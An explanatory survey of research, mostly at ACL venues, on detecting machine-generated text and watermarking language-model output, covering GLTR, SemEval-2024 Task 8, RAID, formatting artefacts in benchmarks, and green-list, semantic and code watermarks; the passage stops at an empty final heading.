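# Detecting and Watermarking Machine-Generated Text: Research at Association for Computational Linguistics Venues

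## How machine-written text is recognised: word statistics and GLTR

Machine-generated text detection is the task of deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Some researchers build detectors, programs that look for statistical traces left as a by-product of generation. Others build watermarks, hidden signals added to the text during or shortly after generation so that someone can check for them later.

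Much of this research has appeared at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a scientific society founded in 1962. The society holds an annual meeting, also called ACL, and its European, North American and Asia-Pacific chapters (EACL, NAACL and AACL) hold their own conferences. ACL's *About Conferences* (2013) lists EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing) alongside them. The main conferences also publish companion proceedings, called Findings, for papers that were not accepted for the main programme but were still good enough to publish, as KInIT's *Quality of ACL "Findings"* explains. *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, the series' page in the society's online archive, lists 1,388 papers for ACL 2025. SemEval, a workshop series sponsored by an ACL special interest group, runs shared tasks, which are competitions where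 teams submit systems and the organisers score them on the same test data.

### Next-token probabilities and the trace they leave

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In their example, simplified to a vocabulary of four words, the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", compared with 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

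To write with such a model, a program chooses one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always chooses the most likely token, which produces generic, repetitive prose. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so "all" would come up 44 times in 100. This also works badly. Each odd token in the tail of the distribution is very unlikely, but there are so many of them that one is occasionally drawn and the text turns into nonsense.

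Most generators therefore use a compromise:

- Temperature sampling divides the model's raw scores by a number before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59; at 0.1 it rises to 0.95.
- Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, often 40, and draws from those.
- Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to some total, such as 0.95. The pool widens where many words would do and narrows where few would.

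At the usual settings, each of these steers the text away from unlikely words. People do not avoid unlikely words in this way, and the difference can be measured with perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability per token. To calculate it, one multiplies the probabilities the model gave to the text's N tokens, inverts the product and takes the Nth root.

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

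If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the product of those probabilities is 0.0025. Its reciprocal is 400, and the fourth root of 400 is about 4.5. On average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among four or five equally likely options.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 Large to continue the openings of web documents under different settings. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens and compared their perplexity under the same model with that of human text.

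| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Top 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Nucleus, total 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Random sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Text generated with top-40 sampling reads reasonably well but is much too predictable. Human prose seldom stays with high-probability words for long before using a less likely, more informative one. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is intrinsic to language, since people avoid stating the obvious, and that larger models trained in the same way would not remove the gap. The table also shows that the average gap nearly vanishes with nucleus sampling and reverses with plain random sampling, so the trace a detector relies on depends on both the model and the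 sampling settings.

### Zero-shot detectors, trained classifiers and watermarks

A zero-shot detector uses statistical properties of the text itself and needs neither labelled examples nor a planted signal (*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, 2025). DetectGPT, one of the best known, compares the probability of a passage with that of slightly altered copies. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) explains that a model's output tends to sit near a local peak of the model's own probabilities, so small changes usually make it less likely.

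A trained classifier learns from texts labelled "human" or "machine". Developers usually start with a pretrained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa and train it further on these texts. The classifier is fast and needs only the text as input, but *MD-ProTector* (2026) notes that its performance can degrade when the domain (the kind of text) or the generator changes.

Adding a watermark typically requires access to the generation process, so it depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. The checker can then test for a known pattern instead of guessing at one the model left by accident.

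### Thresholds, errors and base rates

Detectors generally give a text a score and classify it as machine-written if the score is above a chosen threshold. The detection rate is the share of machine-written texts that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) therefore set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate before comparing detection rates in *RAID*, a large benchmark from the ACL conference.

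AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. However, the average includes thresholds that nobody could use in practice, such as those that would wrongly flag half of all human-written texts.

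Even a low false positive rate can produce many false accusations when most texts are human-written. Suppose a teacher has 100 essays, 10 of them machine-written, and a detector with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. On average, it flags 8 of the machine-written essays and 4.5 of the 90 human-written ones, so 36% of the flagged essays are human-written. If 50 of the essays were machine-written, the same detector would flag 40 of them and 2.5 human-written ones, and the human-written share would drop to about 6%. The teacher therefore cannot judge how far to trust a flag from the detector's error rates alone.

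### GLTR

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) turned the idea that machine-written text is overly predictable into a tool that lay readers could use. They presented *GLTR* (Giant Language model Test Room, pronounced "glitter") in the system demonstrations track of the 2019 ACL meeting in Florence. People were worried at the time about abuse such as false articles, misleading reviews, and the fake public comments against net neutrality that someone had produced with a simple text generator.

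GLTR runs a text through a language model and looks up, at each position, what the model expected to come next. It then applies three tests:

1. the probability the model gave to the word that actually appears;
2. that word's rank among all the words the model could have predicted;
3. the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how unsure the model was before the word appeared.

The four-word vocabulary from earlier shows how probability, rank and entropy differ. If the text continues "So long and thanks for your", the word "your" has a probability of 0.15 and a rank of 3. The entropy is about 1.75 bits, close to the 2 bits for four equally likely words, so no word was strongly favoured and a third-ranked word is not very surprising. If the model had given "all" a probability of 0.95, the entropy would be about 0.29 bits, and any other word would stand out.

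The tool's main display colours each word by its rank in the model's predictions. Words in the top ten are green, those in the rest of the top 100 yellow, those in the rest of the top 1,000 red and all others purple. Pointing at a word shows the model's top five predictions for that position, and three histograms above the text summarise the whole passage. The public version could use either the smallest GPT-2 model, which processes text from left to right, or BERT, which uses 30 words on each side of the one it is predicting.

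GLTR colours machine text mostly green and yellow. On the website, Strobelt and Gehrmann show this with a sample that was famous in 2019, a news story about English-speaking unicorns written by the largest GPT-2 model. It has no purple words and only a few red ones, even though a much smaller version of the model did the scoring. A scientific abstract from *Nature* has many words in both colours. They also noticed that the informative parts of a text are almost always red or purple, because surprising terms convey the message.

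To test whether the colours help distinguish human from machine text, Gehrmann and colleagues took 50 articles from each of six sources. The three human sources were children's books, the *New York Times*, and abstracts from *Nature* and *Science*. The three machine sources were GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-2 with top-40 sampling, and Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s automatic system for local sports and election reports. They fitted simple classifiers on two human and two machine sources, tested them on the remaining pair, and repeated this for every combination.

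| What the classifier saw | AUC |
|---|---|
| Which words occur (a "bag of words") | 0.63 ± 0.11 |
| Average word probability, GPT-2 | 0.71 ± 0.25 |
| Average word probability, BERT | 0.70 ± 0.27 |
| Share of words in each colour, GPT-2 | 0.87 ± 0.07 |
| Share of words in each colour, BERT | 0.85 ± 0.09 |

Word rank worked best, and it remained effective across sources. Average probability varied so much between combinations that it may have been no better than guessing on some. Under GPT-2, the human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the machine texts; under BERT, the ratio was 1.67. The table omits entropy, but a separate comparison of *New York Times* articles with GPT-2 text suggested that human writers use unlikely words even where the model's predictions have low entropy, meaning that a few words receive most of the probability.

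These are good results for four numbers per document, but they rest on 300 texts. An AUC of 0.87 also doesn't show how many machine-written texts GLTR would catch at an acceptable false positive rate. The coloured display needs no labelled examples, but the classifiers that produced the AUC figures used them to learn how to weigh the colours, so the test was not strictly zero-shot.

Thirty-five student volunteers from a university class on language technology judged which texts were real, with a limit of 90 seconds. They saw five texts without the coloured overlay and then five with it. Each set contained two GPT-2 texts, one Heliograf report and two *New York Times* passages. Accuracy was 54.2% without the overlay and 72.3% with it.

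The students' initial accuracy was below the 60% they would have scored by answering "machine" every time, since three of every five texts were machine-written. They took 56% of the texts for real when only 40% were, and they trusted Heliograf's texts (68.6%) more than GPT-2's (51.4%).

It is unclear how much of the 18-point gain came from the overlay, because every student did the round without it first. Between the rounds, the researchers also gave a brief tutorial on the tool, showing a human passage beside a generated one, so the students began the second round with both practice and instruction. Gehrmann and colleagues assigned texts to the rounds at random, which makes easier texts an unlikely explanation, and they adjusted for whether a student was a native speaker and how hard the student found the task. Neither step accounts for the order of the rounds. They could have had half the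 class start with the overlay, or given a second group the tutorial without the overlay. The study therefore supports the combination of tool, tutorial and practice, and the paper's phrase "without any prior training" is somewhat overstated. Fewer than half the students (42.1%) said that the interface had made them more accurate.

### An assumption from the time of GPT-2

GLTR works only if generators stick to likely words, as they commonly did in 2019, and the article test reflected that practice. A generator with top-40 sampling can never pick a word that it ranks 41st or lower, so GLTR will colour its output green and yellow if the detecting model ranks words similarly. Gehrmann and colleagues recognised that someone might deliberately sample from the tail to fool GLTR, but expected this to make the text less coherent. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed that same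 spring, weakens this argument because it brought average perplexity close to the human level while improving the writing. It would not necessarily defeat a test of ranks, because it still cuts off the far tail.

The shift to chat models has helped GLTR in some respects. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimated the average number of plausible next tokens a model has at each step, before and after alignment tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In the Llama models they tested, tuning cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. With so few candidates left, the sampling method makes much less difference, and the output favours likely words largely because of the model's training, whatever settings the user picks.

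Dugan and colleagues tested detectors on text from eleven generators, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The detectors were better at identifying text from chat models than from their untuned base versions, and better with greedily decoded text than with randomly sampled text. GLTR detected 62.6% of the unaltered machine texts at a 5% false positive rate.

Yang and colleagues measured concentration in the model's own probabilities, but an outside detector usually has to score the text with a different model. In the RAID collection, human text has an average perplexity of 21.2 under GPT-2 XL, against 9.3 for ChatGPT and 13.4 for GPT-4, so text from these two models is still more predictable than human text under a model from 2019. But text from MPT-30B, an open model in the same collection, averages 66.9, and text from its chat version averages 56.3. A detector that treated high perplexity as a sign of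 human writing would misclassify the text from both MPT models as human.

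## Detectors compared on shared collections of text

Gehrmann and colleagues tested GLTR on 300 texts they had picked themselves. If every research group picks its own texts, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better detector or easier texts. Researchers therefore compare detectors on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled texts, and in shared tasks such as those at SemEval.

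### SemEval-2024 Task 8

More than 100 teams entered Task 8 of the 2024 SemEval workshop, which Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024) describe in *SemEval-2024 Task 8*. Most of the data came from M4, a collection from the EACL 2024 conference that covers several generators, domains and languages. The task had three parts:

- Subtask A: decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text, with one track for English and another for several languages.
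- Subtask B: name the generator.
- Subtask C: find the point where a machine took over a text that a person had begun.

For the English track of subtask A, the teams trained their detectors on about 63,000 human and 56,000 machine texts from Wikipedia, the how-to site WikiHow, Reddit, arXiv (a repository of scientific papers) and PeerRead (a collection of peer reviews). The test set unexpectedly contained only student essays, 16,272 by people and 18,000 by machines. GPT-4 wrote a sixth of the machine essays but none of the training texts.

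About 125 teams took part. The organisers' baseline, a RoBERTa classifier, labelled 88.47% of the essays correctly, and only 15 teams beat it. Genaios, a team from Valencia, won with 96.88%.

*Genaios at SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Sarvazyan, González and Franco-Salvador, 2024) describes the winning system, which, like GLTR, relies on next-token predictions. The system runs each text through four LLaMA-2 models, a base and a chat version in each of two sizes. It records three numbers per token from each model: the log probability of the token that appeared, the log probability of the model's top choice, and the entropy. A small neural network with 85,000 trainable parameters then classifies the text from the sequence of tokens, each represented by its 12 numbers.

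Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of scoring models. On the development data, the same design reached 67.42% with GPT-2 models and 75.86% with the two base LLaMA-2 models. Adding the chat versions of LLaMA-2 raised accuracy to 85.98%. Sarvazyan and colleagues think the chat versions helped because the generators in the data had been through similar tuning. If so, a detector of this kind needs new scoring models as generators change.

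### False positives on unfamiliar essays

Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed machine text and a wrongly flagged human text. The results table doesn't list false positive rates, but they can be calculated from its figures for precision (the share of flagged texts that are machine-written) and recall (the detection rate).

false positives = recall × 18,000 × (1 − precision) / precision

Genaios had a recall of 98.03% and a precision of 96.11%, which implies 714 false positives, or 4.4% of the 16,272 human essays. Sarvazyan and colleagues report the same count. The same calculation gives much higher false positive rates for other entries.

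| System | Accuracy | Machine essays caught | Human essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genaios (1st) | 96.88% | 98.03% | 4.4% |
| AISPACE (11th) | 90.52% | 99.92% | 19.9% |
| Baseline | 88.47% | 84.02% | 6.6% |
| TM-TREK (21st) | 86.43% | 99.99% | 28.6% |
| Collectivized Semantics (62nd) | 75.35% | 99.39% | 51.2% |
| RUG-1 (117th) | 52.52% | 100% | 100% |

The system in 62nd place, in the middle of the ranking, caught nearly every machine-written essay but also wrongly flagged 51% of the human-written ones. Of the 15 teams with higher accuracy than the baseline, 11 flagged more human-written essays than the baseline did.

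These errors concern only essays by people, so GPT-4 cannot be the cause. The human texts came from a new domain. The classifiers had learned human writing from encyclopedia articles, forum posts and abstracts, and the typical system mistook about half of the students' essays for machine text. The runner-up, USTC-BUPT, had prepared for a change of domain. Its classifier had a second output that predicted the domain, and the team reversed the training signal from that output so that the network learned features that reveal little about the domain. Wang and colleagues report a gain of about 8 points over the RoBERTa baseline.

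The weaker systems may have been better than their results suggest. A system that gives human essays high scores and machine essays even higher ones would also flag half of the human essays if its threshold were too low, and raising the threshold would fix this. But the teams didn't have the human-written essays of the same kind that they needed to choose a better threshold.

USTC-BUPT won the multilingual track with 95.99% on a test in English, Arabic, German and Italian, although the teams had no Italian texts to train on. In subtask B, AISPACE correctly attributed 90.85% of the essays to a person or one of five generators, compared with 74.61% for the baseline and about 17% for guessing. Locating the switch from human to machine text was harder. TM-TREK won with an average error of 15.68 words, compared with 21.54 for the baseline, and only 11 of 30 teams beat the baseline. Each text had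 at most one switch, whereas someone who writes with a chatbot may go back and forth many times.

### RAID

M4 covers many generators and domains, as does MAGE, a collection of about 447,000 texts from 27 models in ten domains, but neither varies the sampling settings systematically. Dugan and colleagues built RAID to fill this gap. They took about 2,000 human documents from each of eight domains, including news, recipes, poetry and film reviews, and had eleven models write a counterpart to each. They used greedy decoding and random sampling, with and without a repetition penalty where the model allowed one, and then made altered copies, for a total of over 6 million texts.

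They ran 12 existing detectors on the collection without training any of them on it, and set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate. The table gives the detection rates of four detectors on unaltered text. Originality and GPTZero are commercial products. Binoculars is a zero-shot detector that compares how unlikely a text is under one model with how unlikely that model's predictions are under a second one.

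| Detector | All generators | Best generator | Worst generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 85.0% | 99.1% (GPT-2) | 58.1% (MPT) |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 99.6% (ChatGPT) | 45.2% (MPT) |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 99.4% (ChatGPT) | 24.8% (MPT) |
| GLTR | 62.6% | 85.1% (GPT-3) | 35.4% (MPT) |

All four detectors did worst on text from the base version of MPT, the open model whose text has a much higher average perplexity than human writing. Detection also varied by domain. RADAR, a trained classifier, caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but only 0.4% of its film reviews.

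A repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens, lowered detection rates by up to 38 points. On news articles, Binoculars' detection rate was 100% for one combination of generator and settings and 0.1% for another. Across six kinds of alteration to the text, detection rates ranged from 9.3% to 96.7% for Originality, from 37.7% to 80.3% for Binoculars, and only from 61.0% to 66.2% for GPTZero.

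Dugan and colleagues set the thresholds on RAID's own human texts, so users can expect similar detection rates only with a threshold that suits the texts they are checking. No threshold lowered the false positive rate of ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, to 5%; it stayed at 16.9%. Dugan and colleagues oppose using detectors "in any sort of disciplinary or punitive context" because of such errors and the evidence of bias against non-native writers of English.

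### Training on the benchmark

In autumn 2024 the RAID team ran a competition to test how well detectors worked after training on the collection. Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the results in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, a paper from a workshop at COLING, a conference run by a separate organisation, the International Committee on Computational Linguistics. Nine teams submitted 23 detectors. Several teams caught over 99% of the machine texts at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 85.0% for the best detector in the original study.

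According to *Leidos at GenAI Detection Task 3* (2025), the Leidos team took the first four places without an elaborate system. It trained versions of Distil-RoBERTa, a compact pretrained model, on RAID.

The entrants nearly closed the gap on RAID, but every domain and generator in the test had appeared in the training data. The competition showed that one detector can learn many known sources at once, which had been in doubt. It did not test detectors on an unseen domain, as the harder part of the SemEval test did with essays. The Leidos team reports that its best model also worked on unseen domains and generators in internal tests.

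Other work suggests that such transfer is unreliable. In the preprint *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained five classifiers on answers from either ChatGPT or Mistral-7B, along with human answers to the same questions. They first matched the human and machine answers for length, because chatbots tend to write longer answers and a classifier could otherwise have scored well using length alone. All five classifiers had an AUC of at least 0.994 when tested on the collection they were trained on, and all did worse on the other collection.

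### Formatting artefacts

Length is only one such shortcut. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) looked for others in ten sets of scientific texts from six published collections. Six of the sets come from M4 and its successors. Their October 2026 preprint, *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, describes a deliberately crude classifier that receives 27 superficial features, such as average word length, the rate of each punctuation mark and the number of line breaks, but not the words themselves.

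They scored the crude classifier by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for human texts and the F1 for machine texts. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, and a perfect score is 1.0. The crude classifier scored between 0.833 and 0.997. On the three sets of arXiv abstracts it scored at least 0.951, while the best of the three real detectors in their main comparison scored at most 0.868.

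The explanation for the arXiv sets is formatting. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with a typical line of 76 characters, while the models returned each abstract as an unbroken block. Every human abstract in the M4 and SemEval sets also contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine abstracts. Checking for a double space alone therefore classified about 99% of SemEval's arXiv abstracts correctly.

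To test whether existing detectors rely on such cues, Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the line breaks in machine-written abstracts to match the human ones, without changing any words. As a control, they gave the same abstracts the formatting typical of machine text. For one widely used detector, a RoBERTa classifier released with an early collection of ChatGPT answers, the classification changed on 42% to 58% of the arXiv abstracts it had classified correctly, after subtracting the effect of the control. These were a minority of all the machine-written abstracts, because the detector had initially caught fewer than half of them. The detailed results show that its score fell by an average of 0.20 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, figures that the preprint's abstract gives as the share of changed classifications (20% to 27%). RADAR's scores on the arXiv sets hardly changed.

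The artefact also harms detectors trained on these texts. A RoBERTa classifier trained on any of the arXiv sets had a macro-F1 of at least 0.995 on abstracts from the same set. Its score fell to 0.333 on four other collections, the same as a program that gives every text the same label. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy removed the formatting differences before training, the average on those four collections rose to 0.652. DeBERTa, a similar model, scored only 0.69 to 0.77 on the arXiv sets because it discards line breaks when it splits text into tokens. A ranking on such a benchmark could therefore depend on how each model handles white space.

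Some easy benchmarks don't have this fault. On the seven other sets, removing the formatting differences lowered the crude classifier's score by at most 0.027. In the computer science and physics abstracts, the main clue was average word length, which is a real difference in style between the people and the models.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy also compare their crude classifier with the winners of shared tasks, but the comparison is unfair to the SemEval teams. The crude classifier was trained and tested on the same kind of abstract, while the SemEval systems were tested on student essays, so line breaks in the abstracts do not explain the winning scores. They may explain some of the false positives, because a classifier that had learned to associate wrapped lines with human authors would have been more likely to label essays without them as machine-generated. This is a conjecture, but the errors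 of the Genaios system give it slight support. Line breaks appeared in 75% of the machine essays that the system labeled human, and in only 35% of the human essays that it labeled machine-generated.

### Scores on newer generators

Zhao, Chen and colleagues tested 14 freely available detectors on text from more recent models in *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*, another preprint from October 2026. They collected 16,000 human texts (scientific abstracts, short stories, news and Yelp reviews) and gave the first 30 words of each to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3 70B to continue.

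The detectors performed poorly overall. DetectGPT had the highest AUC, 0.742, and Binoculars, which was strong on RAID, had an AUC of only 0.590. The ranking also changed with the domain. A detector based on the average rank of each word came first on scientific abstracts, with an AUC of 0.876, but was close to chance on Yelp reviews, at 0.511.

The detectors performed poorly partly because they were old. Most of the zero-shot methods scored the texts with GPT-Neo, a small model from 2021, and the trained classifiers dated from the time of GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. The study is good evidence against using such tools unchanged on text from current models, but weaker evidence about what an up-to-date detector could do.

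It also shows that a high F1 can be misleading. RoBERTa-Large had the highest F1 of the 14 detectors on news (0.666) and Yelp reviews (0.669), but its AUC was below 0.5 on both. A program that labels every text machine-written gets an F1 of 0.667 when half of the texts are machine-written.

Zhao and colleagues wanted to know more than the average score, so they borrowed a method from exam design. Item response theory treats each text as an exam question and each detector as a candidate. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

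P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the detector's ability, b is the difficulty of the text, and a is how sharply the text separates strong detectors from weak ones. A detector whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Zhao and colleagues used a version with five kinds of ability, since detectors that work in different ways fail on different texts. With the estimates, they picked out 2,088 texts that largely preserved the differences between detectors found on all 32,000. Much of a large benchmark may thus add little to the comparison.

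Detectors trained on recent text score far higher. In the preprint *DETECTRL-X*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) compared 12 detectors on 3.46 million texts in eight languages. The machine-generated text came from DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max. They tested the usual choice between human and machine text, and also a task with a third category for human writing that a model had polished, expanded or condensed. The table shows macro-F1, as a percentage, for Binoculars and for mDeBERTa, a multilingual classifier trained on the collection.

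| Test texts | Binoculars, two categories | mDeBERTa, two categories | mDeBERTa, three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 75.87 | 99.96 | 96.81 |
| Unseen generator | 75.87 | 99.33 | 92.07 |
| Unseen domain | 75.54 | 96.04 | 79.17 |
| Unseen language | 73.65 | 97.63 | 76.26 |

With two categories, an unfamiliar domain hurt the classifier's performance much less than in the SemEval competition. However, the test on new domains used the same four generators as the training data, so the classifier had already been trained on text from each of them.

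Wu and colleagues also report scores at a threshold chosen for a 1% false positive rate. Averaged over all their tests, including altered texts, the two-category score of Binoculars fell from 68.17 to 54.18, while mDeBERTa's fell from 95.48 to 93.20. A smaller comparison by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *MGTEVAL*, found that detectors with similar AUCs can have very different detection rates at a 1% false positive rate. GLTR, with an AUC of 0.94, caught 20% of the machine texts, while Binoculars, with an AUC of 0.96, caught 83%. The test had just 100 human texts, so a single one could shift these detection rates considerably.

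Adding the third category lowered scores more than the strict threshold alone did. On unseen domains at the 1% setting, mDeBERTa scored 90.87 with two categories and 61.48 with three. Wu and colleagues added the category because many institutions accept a person's own text after a model has polished it but restrict text that a model wrote from scratch. The best detectors in their comparison often fail to tell these two kinds of text apart in unseen domains.

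## Watermarks tested by experiment

At SemEval, many detectors misclassified student essays as machine text because the human writing in their training data came from other domains. A watermark avoids this problem because its checker tests for a pattern that depends on a secret key, and a person without the key can match the pattern only by chance.

### An early watermark for translations

Watermarking reached the ACL conferences long before chatbots. In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, an EMNLP paper written mostly at Google, Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011) wanted to keep a translation system from learning from its own output. Such systems train on web pages that exist in two languages, and many of those pages were already machine translations. For Tagalog and English, 50.6% of the content came from pages with an automatic translation module.

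The system produced 100 alternative translations of each sentence. A secret hash function turned each alternative into a random-looking string of 0s and 1s, and the system favoured alternatives with many 1s, as long as they were not much worse than the best translation. Ordinary text should give about as many 1s as 0s, so a large surplus of 1s suggests that a document is watermarked.

At a 5% false positive rate, the test detected 85% of the marked French text. Watermarking lowered the system's score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, by 0.2 points from 26.45. However, one edit to a sentence changed its whole string. Hashing overlapping runs of three to five words preserved more of the signal after an edit, but lowered the detection rate to 77%.

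### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, moved the choice from whole sentences to single tokens. Their paper appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference outside ACL, but many later ACL papers build on it or use it as their baseline. At each step of generation, the program does the following:

1. It combines the preceding token with a secret key to seed a random number generator.
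2. It uses the random numbers to put a share γ of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list.
3. It adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

With δ = 2, each green token becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to the red ones. Suppose "your" is the only green word among the four candidates after "So long and thanks for". Its probability rises from 0.15 to 0.57. If the model had been nearly certain of "all", giving it 0.99 and "your" 0.005, the same boost would raise "your" to just 0.04.

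The checker needs the key but not the language model. It rebuilds the green list at every position, counts the green tokens G among the T tokens of the text, and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator of z is the number of green tokens beyond what chance predicts, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text. With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A text of that length with 90 green tokens has a z of about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000.

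If someone rewords the text so that half its tokens are green only at the chance rate, the surplus of green tokens falls from 40 to 20. The text then has 70 green tokens and a z of about 3.3, below the threshold of 4. At the same rate of green tokens, a reworded text would reach the threshold at 300 tokens, compared with 75 for the original, because halving the surplus quadruples the length needed.

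Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on about 500 texts of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The checker detected 98.4% of them, including all of the 375 texts with the highest entropy. The texts it missed were typically near-copies of passages the model had memorised.

### Weak signals and false positives

Short texts are hard to check because their share of green tokens varies more by chance. With 45% green tokens, as in the example above, a text of 25 tokens has a z of only 2.3.

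Predictable text is hard to watermark at any length. After "The quick brown fox", a person and a model will both continue with "jumps over the lazy dog", whatever the colours of those words. A stronger boost would push the model away from the expected words and spoil the text. Chat models are also harder to watermark because their training concentrates probability on few tokens.

The false positive rate, by contrast, follows from how the key selects the green list. When the list holds a quarter of the vocabulary (γ = 0.25), a writer who doesn't know the key will choose green tokens about a quarter of the time. A detector based on perplexity can mistake simple, predictable sentences for machine text, but these sentences don't contain a higher share of green tokens than others.

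This argument holds only if each token is a fresh random draw, which is not true of repeated phrases. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name ten times gains ten green tokens from a single draw. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each word pair only once. Venugopal and colleagues had the same problem in 2011. When they hashed single words, common words recurred so often that the false positive rate rose far above the intended 5%. Hashing runs of three to five words brought the rate close to 5%.

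### Watermarks that depend on meaning

In the green-list scheme, replacing one word also changes the green list for the next word. Two papers from 2024 therefore base the watermark on the text's meaning, which rewording should mostly preserve. Both use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

*A Robust Semantics-based Watermark for Large Language Models against Paraphrasing* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2023), from the Findings of NAACL 2024, introduces SemaMark, which keeps the green list but changes how the program chooses it. SemaMark converts the embedding of the preceding tokens into a point on a circle, divides the circle into sections, and uses the section's number as the seed. A small shift in meaning usually leaves the point in the same section, so the seed stays the same. After a program translated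 marked texts into another language and back, SemaMark had an AUC of 0.969 on one model, compared with 0.909 for the ordinary green list.

*SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; main NAACL 2024 programme) watermarks whole sentences. It divides the space of possible meanings into eight regions, and the region of the previous sentence determines which two are valid for the next one. If a sentence's meaning falls outside the valid regions, the model discards it and writes another. The checker counts valid sentences instead of green tokens. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, before and after GPT-3.5 reworded the texts.

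| Texts | Green list, original | SemStamp, original | Green list, reworded | SemStamp, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 98.4% | 93.9% | 17.4% | 33.9% |
| Books | 99.4% | 98.8% | 17.2% | 55.0% |
| Reddit posts | 97.5% | 97.7% | 27.3% | 47.5% |

SemStamp roughly doubled or tripled the detection rate on reworded text, but it still missed about half of the texts or more. It is also slow, because with a quarter of the regions valid, the model has to write about four sentences for each one it keeps. The number is higher in practice because SemStamp also rejects sentences near the border of a region. Because a text has far fewer sentences than tokens, z is only 3.9 even if all five sentences of a paragraph are valid.

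*k-SemStamp*, a follow-up in the Findings of ACL 2024, draws the regions around clusters of meaning in a particular kind of text. This made the watermark more robust to rewording, but some of the gain disappeared on other kinds of text.

### Watermarks for code

Program code is often short and predictable. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023; ACL 2024) uses three sets of Python problems, in which the human solutions average 57 tokens. One wrong token can also stop a program from working, so a strong watermark does more damage to code than to prose.

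SWEET, a method from Lee and colleagues, leaves predictable tokens alone and boosts green tokens only where the entropy of the model's prediction is above a threshold. The checker counts only those positions. They compared SWEET with the ordinary green list on code generated by the open model StarCoder. For each method, they chose the settings that gave the best detection while lowering the share of working programs by at most about a tenth. The false positive rate was below 5%.

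| Problem set | Working programs, unmarked | Green list: working | Green list: detected | SWEET: working | SWEET: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 83.5% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% | 17.8% | 33.8% | 59.0% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 23.9% | 15.2% | 23.7% | 38.4% |

Ordinary detectors did little better than guessing on this code. DetectGPT, for example, had an AUC between 0.43 and 0.61. Unlike the green list, SWEET requires the checker to run a language model to find the unpredictable positions, but Lee and colleagues report that a smaller model than the original is good enough.

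### Text marked after generation

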